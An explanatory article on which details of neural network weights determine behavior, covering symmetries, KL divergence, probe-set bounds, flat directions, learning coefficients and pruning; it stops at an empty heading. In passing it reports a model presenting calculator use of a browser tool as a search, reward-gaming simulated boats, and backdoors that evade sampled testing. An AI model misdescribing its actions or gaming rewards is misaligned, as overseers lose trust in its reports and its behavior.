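# Which details of a neural network's weights determine its behavior

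## What weights are and what it means for two models to behave the same

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, and together with the architecture (which operations happen and in what order) they determine what the network computes. A small image classifier may have a few million weights, while the largest language models have trillions. Once training ends, the weights are a file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy, shrink or edit.

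Some of a network's weights affect its behavior far more than others. Engineers can delete a large share of the weights, or round them coarsely, with little change in the network's test scores, but changing a handful of others, or in some models a single one, ruins its performance. People therefore need to know which details of the weights determine behavior when they compress a model, check that a copy is faithful, or search a model for behavior that ordinary tests miss. Answering that question requires a definition of "the same behavior", and several are in use.

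### From weights to words

Most networks are stacks of layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, describes a network as a composition of functions, one per layer. The numbers that flow between layers are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay the same.

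A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) defines a language model as a function with fixed parameters that maps a sequence of tokens to a probability for each possible next token. The final layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. In a two-token vocabulary, logits of 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

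To write text, the software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. Greedy decoding removes the randomness by always taking the most probable token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences compound. If a changed model gives every token of a 500-token response a probability 0.1% lower than the original did, the whole response becomes about 39% less likely.

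### Sixteen-bit numbers

Computers store a weight as the nearest number that the chosen format offers. Language models commonly use 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, so a model with 7 billion weights fills about 14 gigabytes. The two usual 16-bit formats, float16 and bfloat16, are both scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, a group of bits holds the exponent, which sets the number's rough size, and the remaining bits hold the mantissa, which sets its digits:

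value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − bias) × 1.mantissa

| | float16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | 1, 5, 10 | 1, 8, 7 |
| Bias | 15 | 127 |
| Largest finite number | 65,504 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| Next number above 1 | 1.00098 | 1.0078 |
| Nearest number to 1/3 | 0.33325 | 0.33398 |

Bfloat16 has fewer digits of precision in exchange for a wider range. It stores 1/3 as 0 01111101 0101011 (sign, exponent, mantissa). The exponent field is 125, which gives 2^(125 − 127) = 1/4, and the mantissa gives 1 + 43/128, so the stored value is their product, 0.33398. Flipping the last bit changes the weight to 0.33203, a difference of about half a percent, while flipping the leading exponent bit changes it to roughly 10^38.

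Computers also round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Between 2,048 and 4,096, neighboring float16 numbers are 2 apart, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 has no effect either. Adding the two 1s together first gives a total of 2,050. A network sums thousands of products at each step, and different chips and programs add them in different orders, so the same weights file can produce slightly different logits on two machines. Hardware often keeps running totals at higher precision, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

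### A ladder of sameness

Claims that two models are "the same" range from very strong to very weak:

| Claim | What has to match | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Identical files | Every bit of every weight | Rounding on different machines |
| Identical outputs on every input | The logits, for all possible inputs | The weights themselves |
| Near-identical probabilities | The next-token probabilities, within a small margin | Close calls between two tokens |
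| Same answers on a test | The top choice on each question | Confidence, and everything outside the test |
| Same average score | The total | Which questions each model gets right |

Checking whether two weight files are identical is trivial. The claim that matters most for behavior is that two models give identical outputs on every input. This does not require identical files, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all the weights attached to them, changes the file but not the function the network computes. Testing cannot establish that two models match on every input, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different prompts of only ten tokens. In practice, comparisons therefore rest on the weaker claims, checked on a sample of inputs.

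The weakest of them, the same average score, is also very common in reports on compressed models. Two models take a ten-question test:

| | Questions 1–6 | Questions 7–8 | Questions 9–10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | right | right | wrong | 8/10 |
| Model B | right | wrong | right | 8/10 |

Models A and B have equal accuracy but disagree on four answers out of ten. Klabunde and colleagues define disagreement as the share of inputs on which the two models' top choices differ. It is at least the difference between the models' error rates and at most their sum. Here the limits are 0 and 0.4, so A and B disagree as much as any two models with these scores could. If B is a compressed copy of A, each of the four answers is a flip, meaning a right answer turned wrong or a wrong one turned right. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) count flips in compressed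 language models. They therefore separate capability metrics, such as accuracy, from distance metrics, which compare a model with its original.

High agreement can also mislead. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, because both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 of them. Chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divide by the largest value that difference could have. With a baseline of 81%, an observed agreement of 90% scores (0.90 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

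Comparing two models' outputs does not show whether they work the same way internally. Klabunde and colleagues note that two models with similar outputs may produce them through dissimilar activations.

### KL divergence

An answer on a test records only the top choice. To compare the whole set of probabilities, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an original model with probabilities P and a changed model with probabilities Q, it is

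D(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) × ln[P(token) / Q(token)]

with the sum running over all tokens. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, "yes" and "no", the original gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the changed model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Then the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226. Swap the roles of the two models and the result is 0.311, so anyone quoting a figure has to state which model is the reference.

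| Original (yes, no) | Changed (yes, no) | KL divergence | Same top token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.226 | yes |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.89, 0.11 | 0.0005 | yes |
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.0008 | no |

The last row shows how two models can assign nearly identical probabilities and still give different answers. When the original model is almost undecided, a tiny change in probabilities can change its answer. In the top row, confidence shifts a lot but the answer stays the same, so a multiple-choice test would not detect the change.

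Published divergence figures are usually averages over many tokens, so they can hide rare, large changes. A model that turns every 90/10 split into 89/11 has a mean divergence of about 0.0005. A model that matches the original exactly on 9,999 inputs in 10,000, but on the other one gives a probability of 0.7% to a token the original was certain of, has the same mean. The small, uniform change is harmless for most uses, but the rare, drastic one might be a planted behavior. Telling them apart requires the individual divergences, or at least the largest ones.

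### The probe set and its arithmetic

Every measure so far compares two models on a finite collection of inputs, called the probe set. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit by defining a "behavioral loss" as the squared difference between a changed network's outputs and the original's on each input, averaged over the probe set and halved. A change that has no effect on those inputs has a loss of zero, even if it changes the outputs on other inputs. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high similarity on one set of inputs does not imply similarity in general, because those inputs may have been easy, and unfamiliar inputs tend to amplify differences.

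If the probe set is a random sample from some population of inputs, we can calculate how large a difference it might miss. Suppose two models differ on a fraction p of the population. The chance that n independent random tests show no difference is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n tests without a difference, we can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate of difference is below about 3/n.

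Drug regulators use the same "rule of three" for side effects that never occurred in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cautions that a drug may still cause a side effect that was not observed. Nazeri and colleagues use a slightly stricter version, which splits the 5% risk of error between an upper and a lower bound. When no events are observed, their upper bound is about 3.7/n and their sampling-based lower bound is zero.

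| Random tests, no difference found | Upper bound on the difference rate (95%) | Chance of catching a one-in-a-million behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 95% |

Ten thousand tests is a large evaluation by ordinary standards. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. A one-in-a-million behavior would occur about a thousand times in a billion queries.

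OpenAI has run into this limit at a much larger scale. Before releasing a model, it replays old user conversations and has the new model write the next reply. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes work on about 1.3 million conversations, but even at that scale the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Behavior also depends on more than the weights. In the accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate after release was 35.2. The model was the same in both settings, and the researchers attribute most of the error to differences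 between the replay and live environments.

The bound in these calculations holds only for the population from which the tests were randomly drawn. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) treat the probability of a rare behavior as a property of the model and the distribution of prompts together, and their estimates vary substantially when they generate the prompts differently.

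They also offer a partial way around the sample-size problem. Their method keeps the prompts with the most extreme responses, searches near them for worse ones, repeats, and multiplies the fractions kept to estimate the probability. If each round keeps one prompt in ten, six rounds reach events of probability one in a million, and some of their estimates took as few as 200 model runs. But the method needs a behavior that comes in degrees, such as response length. If a behavior appears only after an exact password, a nearly correct password produces no partial version of it to guide the search.

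When a model samples its replies, the failures a test finds also depend on the number of tries per prompt. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), a model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family gave no unsafe reply to 4,923 prompts in five tries each. With up to 150 tries, 790 of those prompts (16%) produced at least one. The overall share of unsafe replies rose slightly, from 7.50% to 7.54%, so an audit that reported only that share would have missed these failures.

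### Surviving a change and producing a behavior

Two questions about weights are easy to confuse: which changes leave a model's behavior intact, and which details produce a particular behavior, such as refusing a certain request. Researchers can test the first by deleting or rounding some weights, running the probe set again, and checking whether the measurements hold. An experiment that answers one question may provide very little evidence about the other.

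Deleting weights one at a time can miss weights that matter. If a unit switches on when w₁ + w₂ exceeds 0.5, and both weights equal 1, it stays on when either weight is deleted and goes off only when both are. Testing each weight separately would therefore suggest that both are dispensable, although together they are the whole cause. Deletion can also make a weight seem more specific to a behavior than it is. Cutting a radio's power cord silences it, but the cord has nothing to do with which station was playing. Similarly, a weight whose removal makes a model's output collapse need not contain anything specific to the behavior under study.

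In the same unit, raising w₁ by 5 and lowering w₂ by 5 leaves the output unchanged, because the output depends only on their sum. A search for the responsible weight can therefore fail altogether. A combined change to the weights that barely alters the outputs is called a flat direction. Matveev and colleagues infer from experiments on small networks that much of the redundancy in trained weights lies in combinations of many parameters, so inspecting individual weights or neurons does not reveal it.

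## Theory: why many different weight settings give the same behavior

### Exact symmetries

Some combined changes to the weights leave a network's output unchanged for every input. The smallest example is a network with one hidden unit. It multiplies its input x by a weight w₁, applies the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and multiplies the result by a second weight w₂. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, the output is 6x for positive x and zero otherwise. Weights of 4 and 1.5 give the same function, because doubling w₁ doubles the hidden unit's activation and halving w₂ cancels this. The function also stays the same if w₁ is multiplied by any other positive number and w₂ is divided by that number.

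In a wider layer, swapping hidden units also has no effect, because the next layer still receives the same sum. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d free scaling factors and d! (d factorial) equivalent orderings for a layer of d hidden ReLU units. For 4,096 units, d! has about 13,000 digits.

Other components have symmetries of their own. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list those of the common ones:

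| Component | Change that has no effect |
|---|---|
| ReLU unit | Multiply the incoming weights by a positive number and divide the outgoing ones by it |
| Tanh unit (a smooth alternative to ReLU) | Flip the signs of all incoming and outgoing weights |
| Layer of units of the same kind | Reorder the units together with their weights |
| Final softmax | Add the same vector to every token's weights |
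| Attention head | Transform the query matrix and undo the transformation in the key matrix |

The softmax symmetry adds the same number to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits of 5 and 3 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 0, about 0.88 and 0.12, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits.

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. A head scores pairs of tokens using the product of its query and key matrices, so different pairs of matrices with the same product give the same scores. For a head of width 64, this leaves 64 × 64 = 4,096 free directions in which the weights can change without affecting the scores. The head's value and output matrices also affect behavior only through their product, which adds another 4,096. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released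 in 2019, has 144 such heads and 124 million weights. These symmetries therefore give it about 1.2 million free directions, equal to about 1% of the number of weights, which is far too few to explain how engineers can delete or round so much of a network.

The architecture determines whether the known symmetries are the only exact ones. For tanh networks, Zhao and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain conditions, two networks with the same function can differ only in the order and signs of their units. ReLU networks can have further, hidden symmetries. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(ax + b) always outputs zero when a = 0 and b is either 0 or −1, but no rescaling turns one setting into the other. Zhao and colleagues also describe weight changes that preserve a network's outputs on one batch of data but may alter them on other data.

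### Rescaling and measures of importance

These symmetries make it harder to say how important a weight is. Many tools score a part of a network by its gradient, which is how fast the loss (the error that training minimizes) changes as the weights in that part change. Doubling a head's query weights and halving its key weights leaves every output the same, but it halves the gradient for the query weights and doubles the gradient for the key weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves that this kind of rescaling can put a network's heads in any order of importance.

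Kim made two rescaled copies of a classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative, and checked that their predictions were identical. Kim then used gradient scores to pick 22 attention heads to delete from each copy, and the two selections differed in four heads. After the deletions, one copy labeled 94.84% of validation sentences correctly and the other 50.92%, which is close to chance. Kim applied the rescaling deliberately, and the eight public models in the study needed factors of only 0.84 to 1.08 to balance their paired matrices. Even the mildest rescalings tested changed the rankings, though. The disagreement disappeared in every audit when Kim balanced the paired matrices before computing the scores, or when Kim instead measured how the outputs change when a head is switched off.

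### The behavioral Hessian

Exact symmetry is also too strict a standard for compression, as Matveev and colleagues argue, because a change can alter the outputs and still be too small to matter. Their behavioral loss, which comes from *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), puts a number on such changes. If θ stands for the list of trained weights, δ for a change to them and f for the network's outputs, then over n probe inputs it is

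L(δ) = (1/2n) Σ ‖f(x; θ + δ) − f(x; θ)‖²

For a small change, the outputs move by approximately Jδ. Here J, the Jacobian, is a table of derivatives with one column for each weight and one row for each output on each probe input. Substituting Jδ into the loss gives

L(δ) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ, where H = JᵀJ/n

The matrix H is the behavioral Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss in every direction. There is no term linear in δ because the loss is zero at the trained weights and cannot be negative.

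The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in weight space, each with a number called its eigenvalue. Moving the weights a distance t along one of them changes the behavior by ½ × eigenvalue × t². The outputs change quickly along directions with large eigenvalues, so these leading eigenvectors are the combinations of weights that matter most for behavior. Directions with eigenvalues near zero are called flat because moving along them barely changes the outputs.

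For example, if the one-unit network has weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3 and the only probe input is x = 1, the output is w₁w₂ = 6. The derivatives of the output are 3 with respect to w₁ and 2 with respect to w₂, so H is the matrix with rows (9, 6) and (6, 4). Its eigenvalues are 13, along the direction (3, 2), and 0, along (2, −3).

| Change | New weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 3 | 6 |
| 0.01 × (3, 2), the leading direction | 2.03, 3.02 | 6.1306 |
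| 0.01 × (2, −3), the flat direction | 2.02, 2.97 | 5.9994 |
| Delete w₁ | 0, 3 | 0 |
| Delete w₂ | 2, 0 | 0 |

The steps in the second and third rows are equally long, but the one in the leading direction changes the output more than 200 times as much. Neither weight can be removed, even though one of the network's two independent directions is redundant. The output still changes slightly in the third row because the settings with w₁w₂ = 6 form a curve, and the flat direction is only tangent to it.

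*PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) points out that every direction preserving a network's behavior is flat, but a direction can be flat at one point without reflecting any real equivalence. The size of the probe set also limits how many directions can be non-flat, because H cannot have more nonzero eigenvalues than J has rows. Suppose a language model with 7 billion weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens makes 10,000 next-token predictions. J then has 1 billion rows, so at least 6 billion independent directions are flat on those inputs. Some of these directions are truly redundant, but moving the weights along others would change what the model does on untested inputs.

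### Counting the directions that matter

In a network without nonlinear functions, the number of positive eigenvalues of the Hessian is exactly the number of independent values that determine the network's behavior. *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025) considers a two-layer linear network with 10 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output. The network has 550 weights, but its two weight matrices multiply out to a single row of 10 numbers, and the Hessian has exactly 10 positive eigenvalues.

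In nonlinear networks, the eigenvalues shrink gradually, without such a clean cutoff, so counting the important directions requires a tolerance. Matveev and colleagues therefore start from a reference point, such as all weights at zero, and restore the trained weights along only the k leading eigenvectors. They define the behavioral recovery rank as the smallest k at which the partly restored network reaches a chosen level of performance.

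The researchers controlled the difficulty of the task to see how this number depends on it. They generated the correct answers with a "teacher" network that had random weights, ten inputs, ten hidden ReLU units and ten outputs. They then trained "student" networks with 3 to 20 hidden units to reproduce those answers from 2,048 examples, with five repetitions at each width. Each extra hidden unit adds 21 parameters to a student: ten incoming weights, ten outgoing weights and a bias, which is a constant added before the ReLU.

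Each added unit raised the recovery rank by an average of 10.8 directions up to the teacher's width, but by only 1.7 beyond it. The researchers had placed the change of slope at ten units, but when they fitted its position to the data instead, the best estimate was 9.5. So once a student was large enough for the task, more than 90% of each further unit's 21 parameters were redundant at these tolerances. At tighter tolerances the rank kept growing with width, which the researchers attribute to the many directions of small curvature that then begin to matter.

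The second experiment, on MNIST handwritten digits, had a different result. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 to 160 units each, and between 26,506 and 152,970 parameters. Their recovery rank was a small fraction of the parameter count but grew roughly in proportion to it, even though accuracy only rose from 95.3% to about 97%. Matveev and colleagues take this as a sign that the added width still supplied directions relevant to behavior. The reference point may also have contributed. On MNIST they measured the trained weights relative to their random starting values, which had weakened the leveling-off in the teacher-student experiments. Each width was trained only once, so the data are too limited to determine the cause.

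Pruning, which sets individual weights or whole units to zero, missed much of the redundancy. In the teacher-student experiments, three simple pruning methods kept more and more parameters as the networks got wider, even after the recovery rank had leveled off. Ranking directions by their contribution to the behavioral loss roughly halved the recovery rank, and all three methods kept more parameters than this lower rank. Refitting the output layer after each deletion closed part of the gap. With refitting, the number of parameters kept by removing whole units no longer grew with width, but the number kept by the two methods that delete single weights still did. Matveev and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the fact that an eigenvector can mix weights from every unit in the network. Each eigenvector also has as many entries as the network has weights, so a low recovery rank does not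 provide a way to make the network's file smaller.

These results come from very small networks, because the calculations require a lot of compute. The Hessian also describes the loss only near the trained weights, and a network restored along a few directions can be far from them. The quadratic formula overestimated the true behavioral loss for small k and, in students wider than the teacher, underestimated it for large k.

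The recovery rank can also differ between weight settings that compute the same function, because it uses the eigenvectors and not just the number of nonzero eigenvalues. If the one-unit network has weights 4 and 1.5 instead of 2 and 3, its derivatives become 1.5 and 4. The leading eigenvalue rises from 13 to 18.25, and the leading direction changes from mostly w₁ to mostly w₂, though the number of nonzero eigenvalues stays at one.

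### Following flat directions further

In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) move farther from the original weights. Their method repeatedly takes a small step within the flat directions, then a few training steps to bring the outputs back to those of the original network. It recomputes the flat directions when the old ones are no longer flat. The researchers can also choose where the steps lead, for instance toward weights with the most unusual activations.

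They applied this to an image classifier with 22 million weights, using 512 probe images. The walk changed the weights by only 1.3% in overall size, and the classifier's top choices on the probe images stayed the same throughout. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test that the walk had not used, fell by less than 1%. But the activations changed so much that, by a common measure of similarity, they resembled the original activations less than those of an untrained network or any of seven other trained models did.

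Networks whose outputs match under one set of conditions can behave differently under new ones. In small networks trained to remember three bits, the walks reached weights that still solved the task with over 99.9% accuracy, but one of the altered networks drifted away from its stored values during long periods without input.

Weight changes that barely affect a network's reward can still change its behavior a lot. In another experiment, ten simulated boats had learned to go around a track, earning reward by entering marked tiles in the right direction. Huang and colleagues used the method to change the boats' actions as much as possible while holding only the reward steady. Three of the ten ended up moving on and off a single tile, collecting the reward without making progress around the track.

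The researchers also measured the share of flat directions in image classifiers of various sizes. This share grew with network width and shrank as the number of classes increased, but it was large even for the smallest network on the hardest task.

### Description length and the learning coefficient

Another measure of redundancy is how precisely one must specify the weights. Suppose a network has one weight, w, between −1 and 1, and the loss is w². If we tolerate a loss of up to 0.0001, w can be anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01, an interval of width 0.02. If the loss is w⁴ instead, w can be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, an interval of width 0.2. Specifying an interval takes log₂(2/width) bits, because the full range has width 2 and each bit halves it.

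| Loss | Tolerance | Width of the acceptable interval | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 6.6 |
| w⁴ | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| w² | 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 13.3 |
| w⁴ | 0.00000001 | 0.02 | 6.6 |

At either tolerance, the second loss needs half as many bits. The width of the interval is proportional to the tolerance raised to the power ½ for w² and ¼ for w⁴, and this exponent is the learning coefficient, written λ. With many weights, the interval becomes a region and its width a volume. For small tolerances ε, the volume follows the law

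V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln 1/ε)^(m − 1)

where c is a constant. The whole number m, the multiplicity, exceeds 1 in some cases where branches of the low-loss region cross. The loss (w₁w₂)², for example, is small near either axis, so its low-loss region is a cross, with λ = ½ and m = 2.

If the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, then λ is the sum of their contributions. A weight that enters as a square contributes ½, one that enters as a fourth power contributes ¼, and one with no effect contributes nothing. A model with d weights therefore has λ = d/2 if the loss is quadratic in every direction, and redundancy lowers λ. The Hessian gives less information here, because the curvature at the minimum is zero both for w⁴ and for a weight with no effect.

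Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the learning coefficient to compression through a theorem. Imagine a sender who has to transmit n data points to a receiver. Both know the network's architecture, but only the sender knows the weights. The sender first describes a model and then sends the data in a code based on that model's probabilities, with short codes for likely data. The theorem states that there is a way to do this whose total length exceeds that of an ideal code, based on the true distribution of the data, by

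λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded as n grows

The construction assigns short descriptions to behaviors that occupy a large volume of weight space. It describes the model only to a tolerance of about 1/n, because finer detail would take more bits than it saves in encoding n data points. The leading term of the model's description length is λ log n, where λ equals d/2 for a model with d parameters and no redundancy. With a million data points, each reduction of λ by one saves about 20 bits.

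The proof assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, that no outcome has a probability too close to zero, and that the data points are independent. Urdshals and colleagues call the last assumption "a severe theoretical weakness" for language, where each word depends on the ones before it. They partly avoid the problem by treating each long chunk of training text as one data point.

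A less formal argument links λ to rounding. Rounding weights to a grid divides weight space into small cells, and the loss stays within the tolerance if the cell around the trained weights fits inside the low-loss region. If the cell and the region have equal volume, each weight needs about (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε) bits. This is only a guide, because a cell with a small enough volume can still stick out of a long, thin region.

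### The test on Pythia

Urdshals and colleagues tested the link on Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training. In models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5, which corresponds to a drop of about 40% in the typical probability of the correct next token. The number of levels at which this happened increased almost linearly with the estimated learning coefficient. The straight-line fits had an R² of 0.98 or more (1 would be a perfect fit), but they covered only selected stretches of training, since the researchers left out some saved copies.

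The models were also tested with other ways of disturbing the weights. As the coefficient rose, they generally tolerated less noise when it was scaled to each weight's size, as expected, but the pattern was more complicated for noise of a fixed size.

These fits are weaker evidence for the theory than they seem. The estimated coefficient and the number of levels both rose during training, so many other quantities that grow with training would also have correlated with compressibility. The estimates are also implausibly low, in the hundreds even for models with billions of weights. The formula for bits per weight would then imply that a 6.9-billion-weight model needs less than a millionth of a bit for each weight. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the values are unrealistic and change with the settings of the estimation procedure. The results therefore support a trend within a model's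 training, but the true coefficient of a large language model remains unknown. Even for three-layer networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper bounds at the most degenerate points.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the volume at a fixed tolerance rather than the exponent. They express this volume as the probability that random starting weights would behave like a given trained model. For the Pythia model with 31 million weights, they estimate a probability of one in 10^360,000,000 when the tolerance is a mean KL divergence of at most 0.01.

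Converted to a description length, that is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per weight. Storing the weights at 16 bits each takes less than half as many, so the estimate can't be close to the shortest possible description. One reason is that the method tends to underestimate volumes, which makes the description length too high. Comparisons between networks may be more informative than the absolute figures. In the experiments, networks that overfitted their training data occupied smaller volumes than networks that generalized well, which fits the idea that memorizing examples takes more bits than learning a general rule.

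### Certificates for sets of weight edits

In a quantized model each weight can take only a few values, so it is possible to count settings instead of measuring volumes. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, do this for complete implementations, which include the rules for rounding activations as well as the weights. Their simplest example has three, with equal prior probability:

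| Implementation | Weights | Behavior on the declared inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, −1, +1 | A |
| 2 | −1, +1, +1 | A |
| 3 | +1, −1, +1 | B |

Naming implementation 1 takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Naming behavior A takes log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.58 bits, exactly one bit fewer, because two of the three implementations produce it. A shorter description gives a tighter bound on the model's error on new data. This count doesn't use distance or curvature, so unlike the recovery rank, it doesn't depend on scaling, although it does depend on the prior probabilities.

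A real language model has too many possible weight settings to list, so Eamaz and Soltanalian use the gap between the top logit and its rivals to certify large families of edits to the output layer. Each logit is a sum of weights times activations, so an edit to one weight can change it by at most the size of the edit times the largest activation that weight multiplies on the declared inputs. Suppose the top token always leads a certain rival by at least 1.0. If all the permitted edits together can lower the top logit by at most 0.3 and raise the rival's by at most 0.4, they can shrink the gap by at most 0.7, so the top token keeps its lead under any combination of them. When this holds for every rival on every declared input, every edit in the family leaves the top token unchanged, and there is no need to test them individually.

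For a version of GPT-2 whose output weights are all +1 or −1 (times a common scale), the method found 50,623 weights whose signs can flip in any combination without changing any prediction on 23,735 declared contexts. This gives 2^50,623 weight settings with the same predictions on those contexts, a saving of 50,623 bits. This guarantee depends on the rest of the computation. Storing the model's memory of earlier tokens at lower precision changed the activations, and only 38,783 of the sign flips remained certified across all five storage formats the researchers tried.

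The guarantee covers only the model's top choice on the declared inputs. The probabilities behind that choice may change, which matters when software picks tokens at random. The guarantee is also relative to the unedited quantized model, so any mistakes that rounding introduced earlier remain.

The proof doesn't cover inputs outside the declared set, so the researchers tested a sample of them. In OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, they selected 27,550 output weights and checked them on 8,192 new passages. The check failed on four passages in one storage format and six in another. They conclude with about 98% confidence that the chance of any permitted combination of edits changing a required prediction on a new passage is at most 0.22% in the first format and 0.26% in the second. These limits apply only to text from the same source as the test passages. A backdoor, a planted behavior that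 appears only after a particular trigger, could therefore change under the certified edits if its trigger was absent from the declared inputs and rare or absent in that source.

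## Removing weights: what pruning shows

Pruning is the most direct way to test whether a network needs a weight. Unlike the exact eigenvector calculations of Matveev and colleagues, it is practical for models with billions of weights. The results depend heavily on how engineers choose the weights to delete and whether they adjust the remaining weights afterwards.

### Scoring weights

The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. It ignores the inputs, although a small weight that multiplies a large input can matter more than a large weight that multiplies a small one. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

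| | Weight on input 1 | Weight on input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Output 2 | 3 | 1 |

If the inputs are 10 and 1, the outputs are 0.5 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 7 and 3 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 31. Suppose we have to delete one weight from each row. In the first row, magnitude pruning deletes the 0.5, which cuts the output from 7 to 2. Deleting the weight of 2 instead would have cut it only to 5.

The Wanda method, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, takes the inputs into account. It multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the input that the weight receives, measured over a sample of text:

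Wanda score = |weight| × √(sum of squared inputs over all tokens)

With a single input vector, the second factor is the absolute value of the input. Optimal Brain Damage, an older method from 1989, estimates that setting a weight w to zero would raise the loss by about ½hw², where h is the curvature of the loss with respect to that weight. This is the quadratic formula from the theory of flat directions, applied to one weight at a time. If the loss is half the squared error in the layer's outputs, h is the square of the input, which is 100 or 1 here.

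| Weight | Magnitude | Optimal Brain Damage | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (output 1) | 0.5 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 2 (output 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 (output 2) | 3 | 450 | 30 |
| 1 (output 2) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

All three methods delete the 1 from the second row, but only Wanda and Optimal Brain Damage delete the 2 from the first. These two agree because, for this loss, the Optimal Brain Damage score is half the square of the Wanda score. The original Optimal Brain Damage used the training loss of the whole network, so its h also depended on how later layers used each output.

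Optimal Brain Damage ignores interactions between weights. A successor, Optimal Brain Surgeon, accounts for them. It inspired SparseGPT, a pruning method for language models that also adjusts the surviving weights. In the first row, deleting the 2 and raising the 0.5 to 0.7 brings the output back to exactly 7. The match is exact only because there is a single input. With many inputs, adjusting the surviving weights usually reduces the error without eliminating it.

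Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested the assumption behind magnitude pruning, that larger weights matter more. They deleted weights one at a time and ranked them by how much accuracy fell. At most about 25% of the largest tenth of weights were also in the tenth that most affected accuracy, compared with the 10% expected if the two rankings were unrelated. The true overlap could be higher in their larger networks, where deleting one weight changes accuracy by little more than noise.

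### How much can be removed

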